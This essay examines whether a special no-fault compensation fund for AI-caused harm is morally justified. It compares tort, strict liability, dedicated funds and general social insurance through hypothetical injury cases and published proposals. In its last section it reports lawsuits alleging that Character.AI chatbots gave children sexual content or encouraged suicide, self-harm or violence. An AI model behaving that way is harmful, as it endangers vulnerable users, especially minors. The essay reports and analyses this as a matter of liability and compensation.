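# Is a Special Compensation Regime for AI-Caused Harm Morally Justified?

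## Ways of compensating harm, and what a special regime must show

A special compensation regime for AI-caused harm would pay only people injured by an artificial intelligence system. It would supplement or replace ordinary lawsuits. Governments already run similar schemes for other causes of harm. *Compensation at the Crossroads* (2019), a law review article about self-driving cars, takes as one model the American programme that compensates people for vaccine injuries out of a small tax on each dose. The law on AI-caused harm is still unsettled. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI bring claims, then withdrew it in February 2025 for lack of agreement. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) concludes that claims based on carelessness now depend on each member state's law.

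People lose their sight, limbs and incomes in many ways, and AI causes only some of these losses. A scheme reserved for AI victims would pay one person and not another who has lost just as much, because their losses had different causes. Its defenders need to give a moral reason why the cause should decide who is paid.

### One injury, four routes

Suppose a self-driving car with nobody at the controls hits Nora, a careful pedestrian of twenty, and leaves her blind. Her case extends the examples in Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann's *Accident Law for Egalitarians* (2006), which compares three people who go blind at twenty through no fault of their own. A careless, insured driver hits Amy, a careless driver with only the legal minimum of insurance hits Bill, and meningitis blinds Carol.

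If nobody else pays, Nora bears the loss herself, drawing on savings, family and any insurance she already had. She doesn't have to prove anything about the car, only that her policy covers the treatment. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann think that Carol's insurance, if it is good, will cover her basic medical costs. Nora could expect about the same, but a health policy does not replace forty years of earnings.

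Her next route is tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury for money, called damages. Most claims over road accidents in England and Wales rest on fault liability, which arises only if the defendant was careless or meant the harm. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that an injury of that kind was foreseeable. This is usually easy to show against a human driver. Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that most such cases settle before trial, and that courts treat a driver's fault as a matter of common sense that needs no expert witness.

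Nora has no driver to sue. A car is property, and property cannot commit a tort, so she must find a careless manufacturer, programmer or maintenance firm and prove that its carelessness caused her blindness. If she succeeds, she may recover a large sum. Amy, who can prove her case against a solvent defendant, can expect to recover her medical costs, her lost income and the cost of adapting to blindness, and in some American states a sum for pain and suffering. Bill can prove everything Amy can but will collect only a fraction of his medical bills, because his driver has no assets beyond a small insurance policy.

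Strict liability removes part of the burden, because the claimant must prove that the defendant caused the harm but not that the defendant was careless. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has drafted a strict liability law for the most powerful AI models. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) compares developing these models to abnormally dangerous activities, whose operators are liable for harm "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice".

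In practice, fault and strict liability overlap. English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of an experienced one, which the learner cannot meet, so a learner can be legally at fault even when driving as well as she can. British product liability is nominally strict, yet Nora would have to prove that the car had a defect and that the defect caused her injury. The maker could escape liability by showing that the defect was not there when it supplied the car, or that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. With software that keeps learning after sale, either defence could defeat her claim.

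Great Britain has a stricter rule for this one kind of accident. Under the part of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 headed *Automated vehicles*, the insurer is liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Nora would have to prove those facts and her injury, but not a defect or carelessness. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A newer statute on authorising and regulating these vehicles should come fully into force from late 2027, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* confirms that the 2018 Act still determines who pays first.

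The third route is a special regime, a compensation scheme open only to people harmed by one kind of cause. Most proposals for AI are also no-fault schemes, which pay without proof that anyone was at fault. *Compensation at the Crossroads* describes one for fully self-driving vehicles. Nora would send a short petition and her medical records to the federal road safety agency. She would presumably have to show that such a vehicle injured her, but not that anyone had been careless. The fund would pay her economic losses. The article leaves open how much to pay for pain and suffering, but mentions the vaccine programme's $250,000 cap as a precedent. If she took the money, she would give up her right to sue the car's manufacturer, designer or programmer.

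The money would come from a levy, a compulsory charge imposed on an activity to help fund compensation. Here the levy is a sales tax shared by buyer and seller. The article puts it at about $270 a vehicle once annual sales reach 7.4 million, assuming that automation prevents 94 per cent of crashes. But a 94 per cent fall from 35,000 fatal crashes a year leaves 2,100, and the calculation uses 1,050. Its injury figure is also half what it should be. Correcting both figures raises the tax to roughly $530, which is still modest beside the price of a car.

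The last option is general social insurance, public cover that pays according to loss or need, whatever the cause. Taxpayers and contributors fund it. New Zealand's accident scheme is the best-known attempt at something close to this for injuries, while the American version is patchier and much less generous. The Social Security Administration's *If You're Blind Or Have Low Vision* (2021) introduces the two programmes under which blind people in the United States can claim. Disability insurance depends on a worker's earnings record, and Nora, at twenty, may have hardly any. The average disabled worker receives $1,630 a month in 2026, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Supplemental Security Income is for people with very little money. Its federal rate for a single person in 2026 is $994 a month, or just under $12,000 a year, by the Social Security Administration's figures,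 and that person may own no more than $2,000.

Even this system treats some disabilities differently from others. A blind person may earn up to $2,830 a month before the agency counts the work as substantial, while the limit for other disabled people is $1,690. But the distinction depends on the kind of loss, so the same rule applies to Nora, Amy, Bill and Carol, who are all blind.

### Aristotle's two equalities

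Philosophers still sort these routes using a distinction from Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle first discusses how to divide common goods. A division involves at least two people and two shares, and it is just when the shares are in the same ratio as the people's claims. If one partner put twice as much into a business as the other, she takes twice as much out. This is proportional, or geometric, equality. Aristotle notes that people agree shares should follow merit in some sense but disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence.

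In the next part of *Book 5* he turns to wrongs between individuals, where merit is irrelevant. Whether a good man has defrauded a bad one or the reverse, the judge treats them as equals and considers only the injury. The judge restores arithmetic equality, like someone who finds a line cut into unequal parts, takes from the longer part whatever exceeds half, and adds it to the shorter. If two people hold 10 each and one wrongly takes 3 from the other, they have 13 and 7, and the judge moves 3 back. If the wrongdoer had started with 100, the judge would still move 3, since the aim is for each to have what they had before.

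Bodily injury fits this account poorly, and Aristotle concedes that "gain" is an odd word for what a person gets by wounding someone. Whoever built the car that hit Nora did not gain what she lost. Modern accounts mostly drop the gain and keep the relation between the two parties. In this later sense, corrective justice is the principle that a person who wrongfully causes a loss owes repair to the person who suffered it. Distributive justice covers the principles for sharing benefits and burdens fairly across a society.

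Tort fits the corrective pattern because one defendant owes a debt to one claimant. General social insurance fits the distributive pattern, with disability or need replacing merit as the basis for each person's share. A special regime pays from a common pool, as a distributive scheme does, but eligibility depends on how the loss came about, which a court also examines when it looks for a wrongdoer. Anyone who defends such a regime on distributive grounds has to explain why injury by an AI system in particular should determine a person's share.

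### When a harm counts as AI-caused

Any such scheme must define which harms it covers. Here, a harm counts as AI-caused if it would not have happened without an AI system's output or action, everything else being the same. Morgan expects British courts to read the word "caused" in the 2018 Act in much this way, and the Act also covers accidents that a self-driving vehicle only partly caused. The test does not require blame or malfunction, so a self-driving car that brakes flawlessly on ice but still slides into Nora has caused her injury.

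The but-for test is harder to accept when a person acts on the AI system's output. A hospital's system might recommend too high a dose of a drug known to damage the optic nerve in large amounts. The doctor follows the recommendation, and the patient goes blind. Without the recommendation the doctor would have prescribed the correct dose, so the harm is AI-caused. But the harm also would not have happened if the doctor had not signed the prescription. The test counts every necessary condition of an injury as a cause and does not rank them.

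Who pays depends on which harms the scheme covers. If it covers harms that an AI system partly caused, the patient collects from the fund, and AI companies (or their customers) bear the cost through the levy. If it covers only harms with no human decision in between, the patient has to sue the doctor and prove carelessness, which could be difficult if a competent doctor would also have trusted the system. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal on liability for AI agents, assigns advisory failures that resemble malpractice to ordinary professional liability insurance. *Compensation at the Crossroads* similarly would exclude partly automated vehicles from its fund, on the ground that an inattentive driver is more likely to be at fault in those crashes.

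No version of the fund would pay a patient in the next ward who went blind because her doctor misremembered the same dose, with no computer involved.

No-fault schemes also leave a problem of proof. The first doctor might have chosen the wrong dose unaided. If so, the recommendation made no difference and the harm was not AI-caused, so the patient is excluded from the scheme because of a guess about what the doctor would have done. People will dispute such guesses when money depends on them. Morgan foresees disputes of this kind in Britain over accidents that happen while control is passing between car and driver, because an insurer's position improves slightly if the car was not driving itself.

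### The two comparisons

A moral case for a special regime must justify it over both tort and general social insurance. It must show that a fund treats Nora, and the people who would otherwise have to pay her, more justly than a lawsuit does. It must also give a good reason to pay Nora through a scheme that is closed to Carol, rather than through general social insurance. In *Navigating the future*, Totaro and Raso (2025) argue for a federal fund for victims of self-driving cars as a substitute for tort, but they do not compare it with cover for everyone with the same injuries.

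The British rule shows how different the two answers can be. It is clearly better for Nora than a negligence claim against a software supplier. But as Morgan points out, it also leaves her better off than the victims of human drivers, apparently without Parliament having noticed. Suppose a car swerves in an emergency and hits a pedestrian, and no driver could have done better. If the car was driving itself, the insurer pays, but if a person was driving, the pedestrian recovers nothing in negligence because nobody was careless. Morgan accepts that policymakers might favour this difference as a way to win public acceptance for the technology, but suggests that it may be time for strict liability in both cases. Carol would still get nothing from that reform, but it shows that once payment without proof of fault seems right for one group of victims, it is hard to explain to the others why they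 must do without it.

Reformers defend no-fault schemes by saying that whether a person gets help should depend on how serious the loss is, not on the process that caused it. Vincent (2006) replies in *Responsibility, Compensation and Accident Law Reform* that if the process is irrelevant, it makes little sense to limit a scheme to the victims of one process, such as work, traffic or medicine. The same objection would apply to a scheme for AI. Critics of tort usually complain that proof is too hard and that payment depends on the defendant's solvency. Both complaints are about making a victim's recovery depend on who or what injured her, and general social insurance answers them more completely than a special regime can. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann reach a similar conclusion from luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no choice or fault of their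 own. They want equal terms of compensation for comparable bodily losses, whatever the source.

The sums that existing programmes happen to pay should not settle either comparison. A fund that replaced Nora's lost earnings would easily exceed $994 a month, but only because it was more generous, and a legislature could be as generous to Carol. The comparison with tort should likewise allow for a strict liability rule, which would spare Nora from having to prove carelessness but would not guarantee a defendant who can pay.

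Vincent's argument is conditional, and a defender of special regimes can reject the condition by insisting that causes do matter. But the most familiar reason for thinking so is corrective justice, which seems to favour making the wrongdoer pay and so leads back to tort. The defender therefore needs a reason strong enough to justify treating Nora differently from Carol, but one that does not require Nora to find and sue a wrongdoer. Perhaps AI companies profit by exposing strangers to a risk those strangers never accepted. That may well be a reason to charge the companies, but it is not yet a reason to reserve the money for Nora, because a levy on AI could also help to pay for Carol's care.

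## How proposed AI compensation schemes would work

*In support of “no-fault” civil liability rules for artificial intelligence* (Marchisio, 2021) lists six points on which existing no-fault schemes differ: who is eligible, whether payment follows automatically from the injury or only if better care would have avoided it, whether victims can still go to court, who funds the scheme, whether awards are capped, and whether they cover more than financial loss. The proposals for AI differ widely on these points, and some leave several of them open. They also differ on why there should be a fund at all.

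### Who qualifies, and what they must prove

The simplest rule bases eligibility on the kind of machine that caused the harm. Pearl's fund, set out in *Compensation at the Crossroads*, would cover people injured or killed by fully self-driving vehicles. A 2024 design for a European Union fund uses the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, a safety law that sets strict requirements for systems in that category. Anyone injured by a high-risk system could claim without showing that it was defective, because arguments about how much safety the public may expect would delay payment.

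Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some machine-learning systems fail in ways that nobody could foresee. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes a fund that would pay when a lawsuit fails for this reason. That test alone would be awkward to apply, because the best witnesses on what was foreseeable would often be the maker's own engineers. But the fund would also pay when a lawsuit would be too expensive or complex, which gives most claimants an easier way to qualify.

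Marchisio's proposed fund would pay only if the makers' and programmers' work met scientifically validated standards and there was no evidence that they had been careless. In those cases they would owe nothing, even under strict liability. In all other cases, the victim would have to sue. The scheme is therefore meant to pay without proof of fault but would have to start by looking for fault. A person injured by a careless firm that had since gone bankrupt could end up worse off than one injured by a blameless firm.

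A fund could avoid this by paying both victims and then pursuing the careless firm. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, suggest a similar scheme for AI systems that advise doctors and nurses. Under their scheme, patients are entitled to compensation if the outcome of their treatment was both unexpected and harmful.

In one hypothetical example, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. The department's AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average heart specialist, gives a 76 per cent chance of condition A, 13 per cent for condition B and 11 per cent for eight other conditions combined. She treats the patient for A, but the patient has E, one of the eight, and the treatment for A is very risky for people with E. The proposed fund would pay compensation without an investigation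 into why the system was wrong or why the doctor trusted it.

Holm and colleagues regard this outcome as plainly unexpected, though they concede that no-fault schemes have trouble deciding what counts as unexpected. The system had put the chance of something other than A at about one in four, and a claims officer might not call a one-in-four event unexpected. New Zealand's wording is easier to apply. Its accident scheme covers treatment injuries unless they were a necessary part or an ordinary consequence of the treatment.

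Other medical schemes use different tests, and the choice of test could decide this patient's claim. Sweden, Norway, Finland and Iceland compensate injuries that the best possible care would have avoided, so the patient would succeed only if a first-rate specialist would have spotted E. In Florida and Virginia, the family of a baby with certain neurological birth injuries must prove that the birth process caused the injury, but need not prove that anyone could have prevented it. An equivalent rule for AI would pay the patient on proof that the system's advice led to the harmful treatment, even if every specialist would have given the same advice.

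The narrowest proposal applies to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which the authorities temporarily relax some rules so that firms can test new products on real people. In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) proposes state-backed no-fault cover for people harmed in these trials. Someone injured by the same product after an ordinary launch would presumably have to sue, although Tran also worries about harm from products that have left the sandbox.

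### What the schemes pay, who funds them and who can still sue

| Proposal | Losses covered | Source of the money | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Injury and death | Sales tax on buyers and sellers | Ends when the victim accepts an award |
| 2024 European design | Death, physical injury and mental injury | Firms that put high-risk systems on the market | Remains for property damage; unclear for injury |
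| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Undecided | AI firms, charged according to risk | Ends when the victim accepts an award |
| Marchisio | Undecided, but in standard amounts | Depends on the country | Remains if the maker was careless or missed the standards |
| Holm and colleagues | Unexpected harm from AI-assisted treatment | The state, AI firms or both | May remain for clear breaches by a doctor |
| Tran | Undecided | The state, perhaps with industry | Undecided |

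The proposals are vaguest about what victims would receive. Tran's description could fit a fund that pays for a lifetime of lost earnings or one that pays a few months' rent. Erdélyi and Erdélyi report a common view that guarantee funds should cover only substantial losses, but make no recommendation of their own. The European design excludes property damage so that disputes over it do not delay payments for injury.

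The main disagreement about funding is whether firms may stay out. Pearl would let manufacturers choose whether to take part, but those that did would have to pay their share of the tax and join programmes for sharing data and improving designs. Erdélyi and Erdélyi lean towards making participation compulsory, because a voluntary fund tends to attract the firms that expect the most claims. They model their scheme on the funds that protect bank depositors, and want firms to pay in before anything goes wrong. They would not charge AI users or taxpayers.

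### One claim from start to finish

A hypothetical scheme with invented sums can show how these choices interact. Suppose that Nora, the pedestrian blinded by a self-driving car, lives in a country with a fund for such accidents. The fund covers all financial losses from an injury and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, but it doesn't cover property damage. Anyone who accepts an award gives up the right to sue over the injury.

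Nora sends in her medical records and the car's log, which shows that the car was driving itself when it hit her. A single assessor can approve a claim this simple. If the log had shown a passenger grabbing the wheel two seconds before the impact, the claim would have gone to a panel of three, an arrangement borrowed from the European design.

| Nora's losses (invented figures) | Amount | Fund pays |
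|---|---|---|
| Medical care and rehabilitation | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Lost earnings, as a lump sum today | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Equipment, training and changes to her home | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Pain and suffering | $450,000 | $250,000 |
| Broken laptop | $2,000 | $0 |
| Total | $1,602,000 | $1,400,000 |

Nora's health insurer has already paid $100,000 of her medical bills and takes that sum out of her award from the fund, as Pearl would let car insurers do, so she keeps $1.3 million. If she sued instead and won the full $1.6 million, her lawyer would take a third and the insurer its $100,000, leaving her about $967,000. The fund therefore leaves her better off even if she is certain to win in court.

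If the fund instead capped every award at $600,000, Nora would keep $500,000 after repaying the insurer. Assuming that losing in court would cost her nothing, a lawsuit would be worth more on average than the award if her chance of winning were above 52 per cent. She might still take the award, because she needs care now and a trial could take years. The waiver, which costs her nothing under the generous fund, could then cost her nearly half of what she would keep after winning in court.

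The fund also has to raise the money. Suppose it accepts 200 claims a year at an average of $400,000 and spends $8 million on administration, for a total of $88 million. If two manufacturers each sell a million cars a year, a uniform levy would be $44 a car. But if one firm's cars led to 50 of the claims and the other's led to 150, a levy based on risk would charge them $22 and $66 a car. Erdélyi and Erdélyi admit that risk-based pricing is complicated to administer, but they strongly prefer it, partly because the firms are more likely to accept it as fair.

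If investigators later found faulty brakes in the car that hit Nora, the fund could try to recover its $1.4 million from the manufacturer. Holm and colleagues propose such recovery actions for medical AI, so that the fund does the investigating instead of the patient.

Some of the other proposals would treat Nora's claim differently. Marchisio's fund would reject it once carelessness was found to have caused the brake fault. Tran's would pay only if the car was being tested in a sandbox.

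No country seems to have enacted a fund reserved for AI victims by December 2026, though this is inferred from a lack of reports, not from a survey of legislatures. Britain's rule for self-driving cars requires an insurer to pay instead of setting up a fund. Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill?*, compares sandboxes in the EU, Britain, Utah, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and lists none that expressly commits the state to compensating victims. Utah's law rules out such compensation. Tran also concedes that existing liability rules have not yet demonstrably held back innovation or produced urgent cases, which may help explain why legislators have not acted quickly.

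### The reasons for a fund

Pearl would tax both buyers and sellers because both benefit from self-driving cars. The European design applies the same reasoning to society as a whole. If an activity benefits everyone but injures a few people, they should be fully compensated, and no single firm should bear the cost while its competitors profit from the same activity. The design takes this principle, known as community responsibility, from the royal commission whose 1967 report led to New Zealand's accident scheme. But that scheme covers accidental injuries in general, including those involving ladders and ordinary cars, so the principle gives no reason to limit compensation to harm caused by AI.

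Erdélyi and Erdélyi care most about certainty. They argue that people will not trust AI if they cannot tell whether anyone would compensate them for harm, and that firms will not invest if courts might stretch the law to make them pay for failures they could not have foreseen. A fund would reassure both groups, and could also spread some of the gains from AI more evenly. These arguments are mostly about social welfare. They could justify a fund wherever uncertainty was holding back a valuable technology, but they don't show that people harmed by that technology have a stronger claim to compensation than others with the same injuries.

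Marchisio appeals to solidarity with injured people and to an EU expert group's principle that victims of new technology should be compensated if they would have been in an equivalent case involving a human. This principle supports only equal treatment. If a self-driving car runs a red light, its victim should be compensated because the victim of a human driver who did the same would be. But the principle does not cover the unavoidable accidents that Morgan describes, in which the victim of a human driver recovers nothing in negligence.

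Marchisio also argues that makers cannot prevent errors that nobody could predict, so holding them liable for these errors would not make their products safer and might drive them out of the market. On this view, if AI reduces the total number of accidents, society should accept the few it causes and compensate the victims, as many countries do for rare vaccine injuries. This does give a reason to treat AI victims differently from other victims, since they were hurt by something that protects everyone else. But the argument applies only to systems that reduce accidents overall. Marchisio cites the American estimate that human error causes almost 94 per cent of road accidents, which doesn't show how many accidents self-driving cars would cause if they replaced human drivers.

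Tran's main reason for having the state pay is that it helps create the risk. It chooses the firms, writes the rules of the trial and lifts protections the public would otherwise have. A victim may then struggle to prove carelessness, because the firm did what the regulator allowed. This is a good reason for the state to pay. It also distinguishes the victim from Carol, who was blinded by meningitis, because no official lowered her protection. But the reason depends on the relaxed rules and has little to do with AI. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2015 for financial technology, and a person harmed there in a trial without AI would have the same claim.

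Tran also argues that much AI harm, such as discrimination and disinformation, is too widespread for single firms to put right. A fund modelled on vaccine programmes would be a poor remedy for these harms, because such programmes pay identifiable people for particular injuries.

Holm and colleagues are concerned about unfairness to patients. As doctors come to rely on accurate AI systems, they should make fewer mistakes. But patients harmed by the remaining mistakes will find it harder to prove negligence, because following advice that is usually right is rarely careless. It would be unfair to make these patients find out what went wrong inside a system that even its designers cannot explain. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* likewise calls for insurance or a fund alongside doctors' personal liability.

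Patients had difficulty proving negligence long before AI. Holm and colleagues themselves list the cost of litigation and the difficulty of attributing an error to one person among the standard complaints about medical negligence law. Their two questions would be just as easy to answer for a patient whose doctor misremembered a dose. They seem to accept that their case extends beyond AI, since they hope that cover for AI errors may eventually lead to no-fault cover for all of medicine.

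### Changing liability without a fund

*Artificial intelligence and civil liability* (Soyer and Tettenborn, 2023) proposes keeping AI claims in the courts and sorting them by the kind of loss rather than by how risky the technology is in general. For injury and death, businesses that use or supply AI would be strictly liable if it was defective, meaning that it failed to do what people could reasonably expect of it and so made harm more likely. For example, a miner injured in an underground accident could sue the mining company, the contractor that ran its AI safety monitor, or both. Bertolini (2025), in a study for the European Parliament also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, prefers to make a single operator responsible for each high-risk system.

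For harm to reputation, privacy or dignity, Soyer and Tettenborn want a modified form of fault liability. If an employer's software wrongly identified a worker as guilty of misconduct, for example, the court would ask whether a person who made the same decision would have been negligent. If so, the employer would pay, even if nobody at the firm had been careless. Soyer and Tettenborn propose no new regime for property damage or purely financial loss, but the same test of fault would apply. A stockbroker whose algorithm bought a client a wildly unsuitable investment could be liable.

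Soyer and Tettenborn treat injury differently from property damage because it can ruin a person's life and victims are seldom insured against it, while most owners insure their property. People also find it hard to avoid the risks of AI in hospitals, factories and traffic, and the law already imposes strict liability for injuries from defective products. Existing law gives weaker protection against distress and wounded dignity, so Soyer and Tettenborn see less reason to impose liability without fault for those harms.

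Their scheme is hard to reconcile with one of its own principles, that a decision should not create liability when a machine makes it if it would create none when a person does. If two patients suffered the same injury after the same wrong diagnosis, one from defective software and the other from a doctor, only the first could recover damages without proving negligence. Relying on tort law therefore does not remove the kind of inequality that a fund like Pearl's creates.

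Strict liability also would not help everyone the funds are meant to help. Soyer and Tettenborn would excuse AI defects that science could not have revealed at the time, for as long as product liability law excuses such defects in other products. That would defeat many of the claims for which Erdélyi and Erdélyi designed their fund. Soyer and Tettenborn also would not make insurance compulsory for AI businesses in general, so a person injured by a small firm's robot could win her case but go unpaid because the firm has no money.

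## The argument that liability law leaves AI victims unpaid

Victims who win in court but go unpaid, and others who cannot win at all, suggest an argument for a special regime with three premises:

1. Some people harmed by AI systems cannot recover in tort.
2. They cannot recover because of features of AI, such as opaque systems, unforeseeable behaviour, the number of people who contribute to a system, and AI firms' inability to pay.
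3. When tort fails a group of victims for such reasons, that group should have a compensation scheme of its own.

The word "fails" covers two situations. Nora may have a good claim that she can't prove or can't collect on. Or she may have no claim, because nobody was careless and the car had no defect. In that case tort law has worked as designed, and she is in the same position as a pedestrian hit by a blameless human driver. Anyone who calls this a failure thinks the law should compensate blameless injuries, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

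### Opaque systems

A modern driving system learns from examples and stores what it has learned as an enormous number of numerical settings. An engineer who reads them will not find a rule that made the car ignore a pedestrian. To prove that the software was defective or carelessly built, Nora would need evidence that the maker holds, and even the maker cannot interpret some of it.

Secrecy is the easier problem, since a court can order the maker to hand over its test results and crash records. If nobody can explain why the car acted as it did, a court can presume that the car was defective, and the maker then loses unless it proves otherwise. A legislature can also let victims recover without proving a defect, as Britain's 2018 Act does for self-driving cars.

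An AI system's opacity defeats a claim only where the law requires the claimant to explain the system's inner workings. Courts judge human drivers without inspecting their brains, by comparing their driving with what a competent driver would have done. Soyer and Tettenborn's proposed test for some AI claims works in a similar way.

### Unforeseeable behaviour and the responsibility gap

Erdélyi and Erdélyi designed their fund largely for harm that no one could have foreseen. But fault liability usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but the boy won because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable.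 Similarly, a car maker can foresee that its cars will sometimes hit pedestrians, even if it could not have predicted the software error that made one car hit Nora.

She would still have to show that the maker failed to take reasonable precautions. If the maker tested the car as thoroughly as anyone could expect, she loses because it wasn't at fault. Victims of ordinary accidents without fault face the same problem, and unforeseeability adds little to it. The foresight requirement matters more for AI agents, which carry out open-ended tasks on their own, because they may cause a kind of harm that nobody foresaw.

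In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the same unpredictability can leave nobody morally responsible for the harm a machine causes, a problem known as the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what it would do. Once a machine acts on rules it has learned from experience, its makers and users may lack both the control and the knowledge.

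In *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) retells an example from Matthias in which programmers build a lung cancer detector for places without specialists. They do everything they can to keep it from missing cancers but take much less care to prevent false alarms, and it tells many healthy people that they have cancer. This is a poor example of unforeseeable harm. The programmers could not know which patients would get a false alarm, but they chose a design that made false alarms more likely. A patient who goes through needless surgery could reasonably ask them to defend that choice.

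Another philosopher, Peter Königs, generalises this doubt. According to Da Silva, Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage" because they can arise only where no one was careless or malicious, and in most supposed examples someone was. Da Silva replies that people may properly demand that somebody answer for the harm even where nobody deserves blame.

### Many contributors

The people behind one self-driving car may include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants and the owner. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, imagines a crash involving an engineer and the owner. The engineer's software speeds the car up whenever the road looks clear, and it sometimes treats a brief gap in fog as a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused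 the crash, but together they make the car skid.

Joint and several liability is a standard legal rule when several people are liable for one injury. The victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, and the one who pays can then seek contributions from the rest. Nora would not need to work out what share of the harm the software caused. But she would need at least one liable person, and in Kiener's example both the engineer and the owner are blameless, so neither owes her anything.

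Victims can also have trouble establishing causation. In another of Kiener's examples, the engineer's software and the owner's settings would each have been enough to cause the crash. Under the but-for test, neither caused it, because the crash would still have happened if only one had been removed. Courts often relax the test in such cases, because otherwise two people who each did enough to injure someone could both escape liability.

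Kiener argues that too many people are responsible, and does not think that these complications leave a responsibility gap. The argument begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would still be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgement of his part in it, an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener calls him strictly morally answerable, because he caused a type of harm that he had an obligation to guard against.

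The rest of the argument applies that condition to AI. The engineer who wrote the speed software and the owner who chose the tyres both contributed to the crash and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both must answer to the victim. The testers, designers and consultants must answer too if they contributed, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. A small causal role may weaken a person's duty to answer but does not remove it.

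Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what people owe after such accidents, not as a conclusive argument, and concedes that most philosophers don't recognise strict answerability as genuine responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks the lorry driver is not answerable for the death because it did not reflect the driver's judgement. But even if Kiener is right, Nora may gain less than "abundance" suggests. Someone who is strictly answerable can avoid both blame and legal liability by showing that they took proper care, so Nora could receive sincere explanations from a dozen people and still have no income.

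### Why a gap in blame need not be a gap in liability

The second premise is appealing largely because of the responsibility gap, but someone can owe a victim money even when nobody is to blame for what the machine did. The law often makes people pay without blaming them. An employer pays for an employee's carelessness even if it chose and supervised the employee well, and British insurers pay for accidents that self-driving cars cause. Charging blameless people needs its own moral defence, but that defence does not depend on finding someone to blame.

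Christian List, a philosopher of group and machine agency, applies this to AI. According to Da Silva, List proposes that someone should have to accept strict liability before an AI system may go on the market. Nora would then know whom to claim against, even if philosophers never agreed on who was responsible. If the law let only firms with enough money or insurance accept that liability, she could also expect to be paid.

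A victim can also go unpaid when it is clear who is to blame. If Bill can prove that a careless driver blinded him but cannot collect most of what he is owed, a theory of moral responsibility will not help him collect the rest.

Da Silva's conditions for filling a responsibility gap support treating the two problems separately. People want several things from holding someone responsible, including blame, an apology and compensation. Da Silva thinks a person should be called on to fill a gap only when there is no other way to achieve the good in question. Insurance can replace Nora's earnings without anyone taking responsibility for her injury, so the need for compensation alone is seldom a reason to pretend that someone is responsible. But an insurer's apology is a poor substitute for one from a person who takes responsibility.

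### Defendants who cannot pay

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that often imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then brought claims that its chatbots had given children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. Early in 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent. Google, where both company founders now work, also agreed to settle.

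On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a US court supervises how its debts are handled. The company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets and more than $50 million in debts, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports.

An auction then produced two winning bids. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's own statement, puts the bid for the app and the ongoing business at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), from The News International, gives the cash part as $24.7 million. Disney made the other bid, $20 million, mainly for a licence to use some of the company's intellectual property. A judge is due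 to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

Character Technologies wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge allows this in full, the buyers will not take on the families' claims, and whatever the company still owes the families will have to come from the sale money, its remaining assets or insurance. People with injury claims are usually paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If, to use invented figures, $20 million were left for ordinary creditors owed $60 million, each would receive a third of what they are owed, so a family with a $3 million claim would get $1 million.

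The bankruptcy shows that families can face an insolvent AI defendant, but whether they will go unpaid is still unclear. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), an article on a small website, found nothing about the treatment of the lawsuits in the early court filings it reviewed. The company's statement on the auction does not mention the lawsuits, and a lawyer for several of the families declined to comment on the bankruptcy. These accounts also leave open whether the company had paid the five settlements before it filed, how many claims remain, and whether insurance covers any of them.

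It is also doubtful that the lawsuits bankrupted the company. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company said legal costs contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny, citing the chief executive's court declaration, reports that the company spent an average of $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month.

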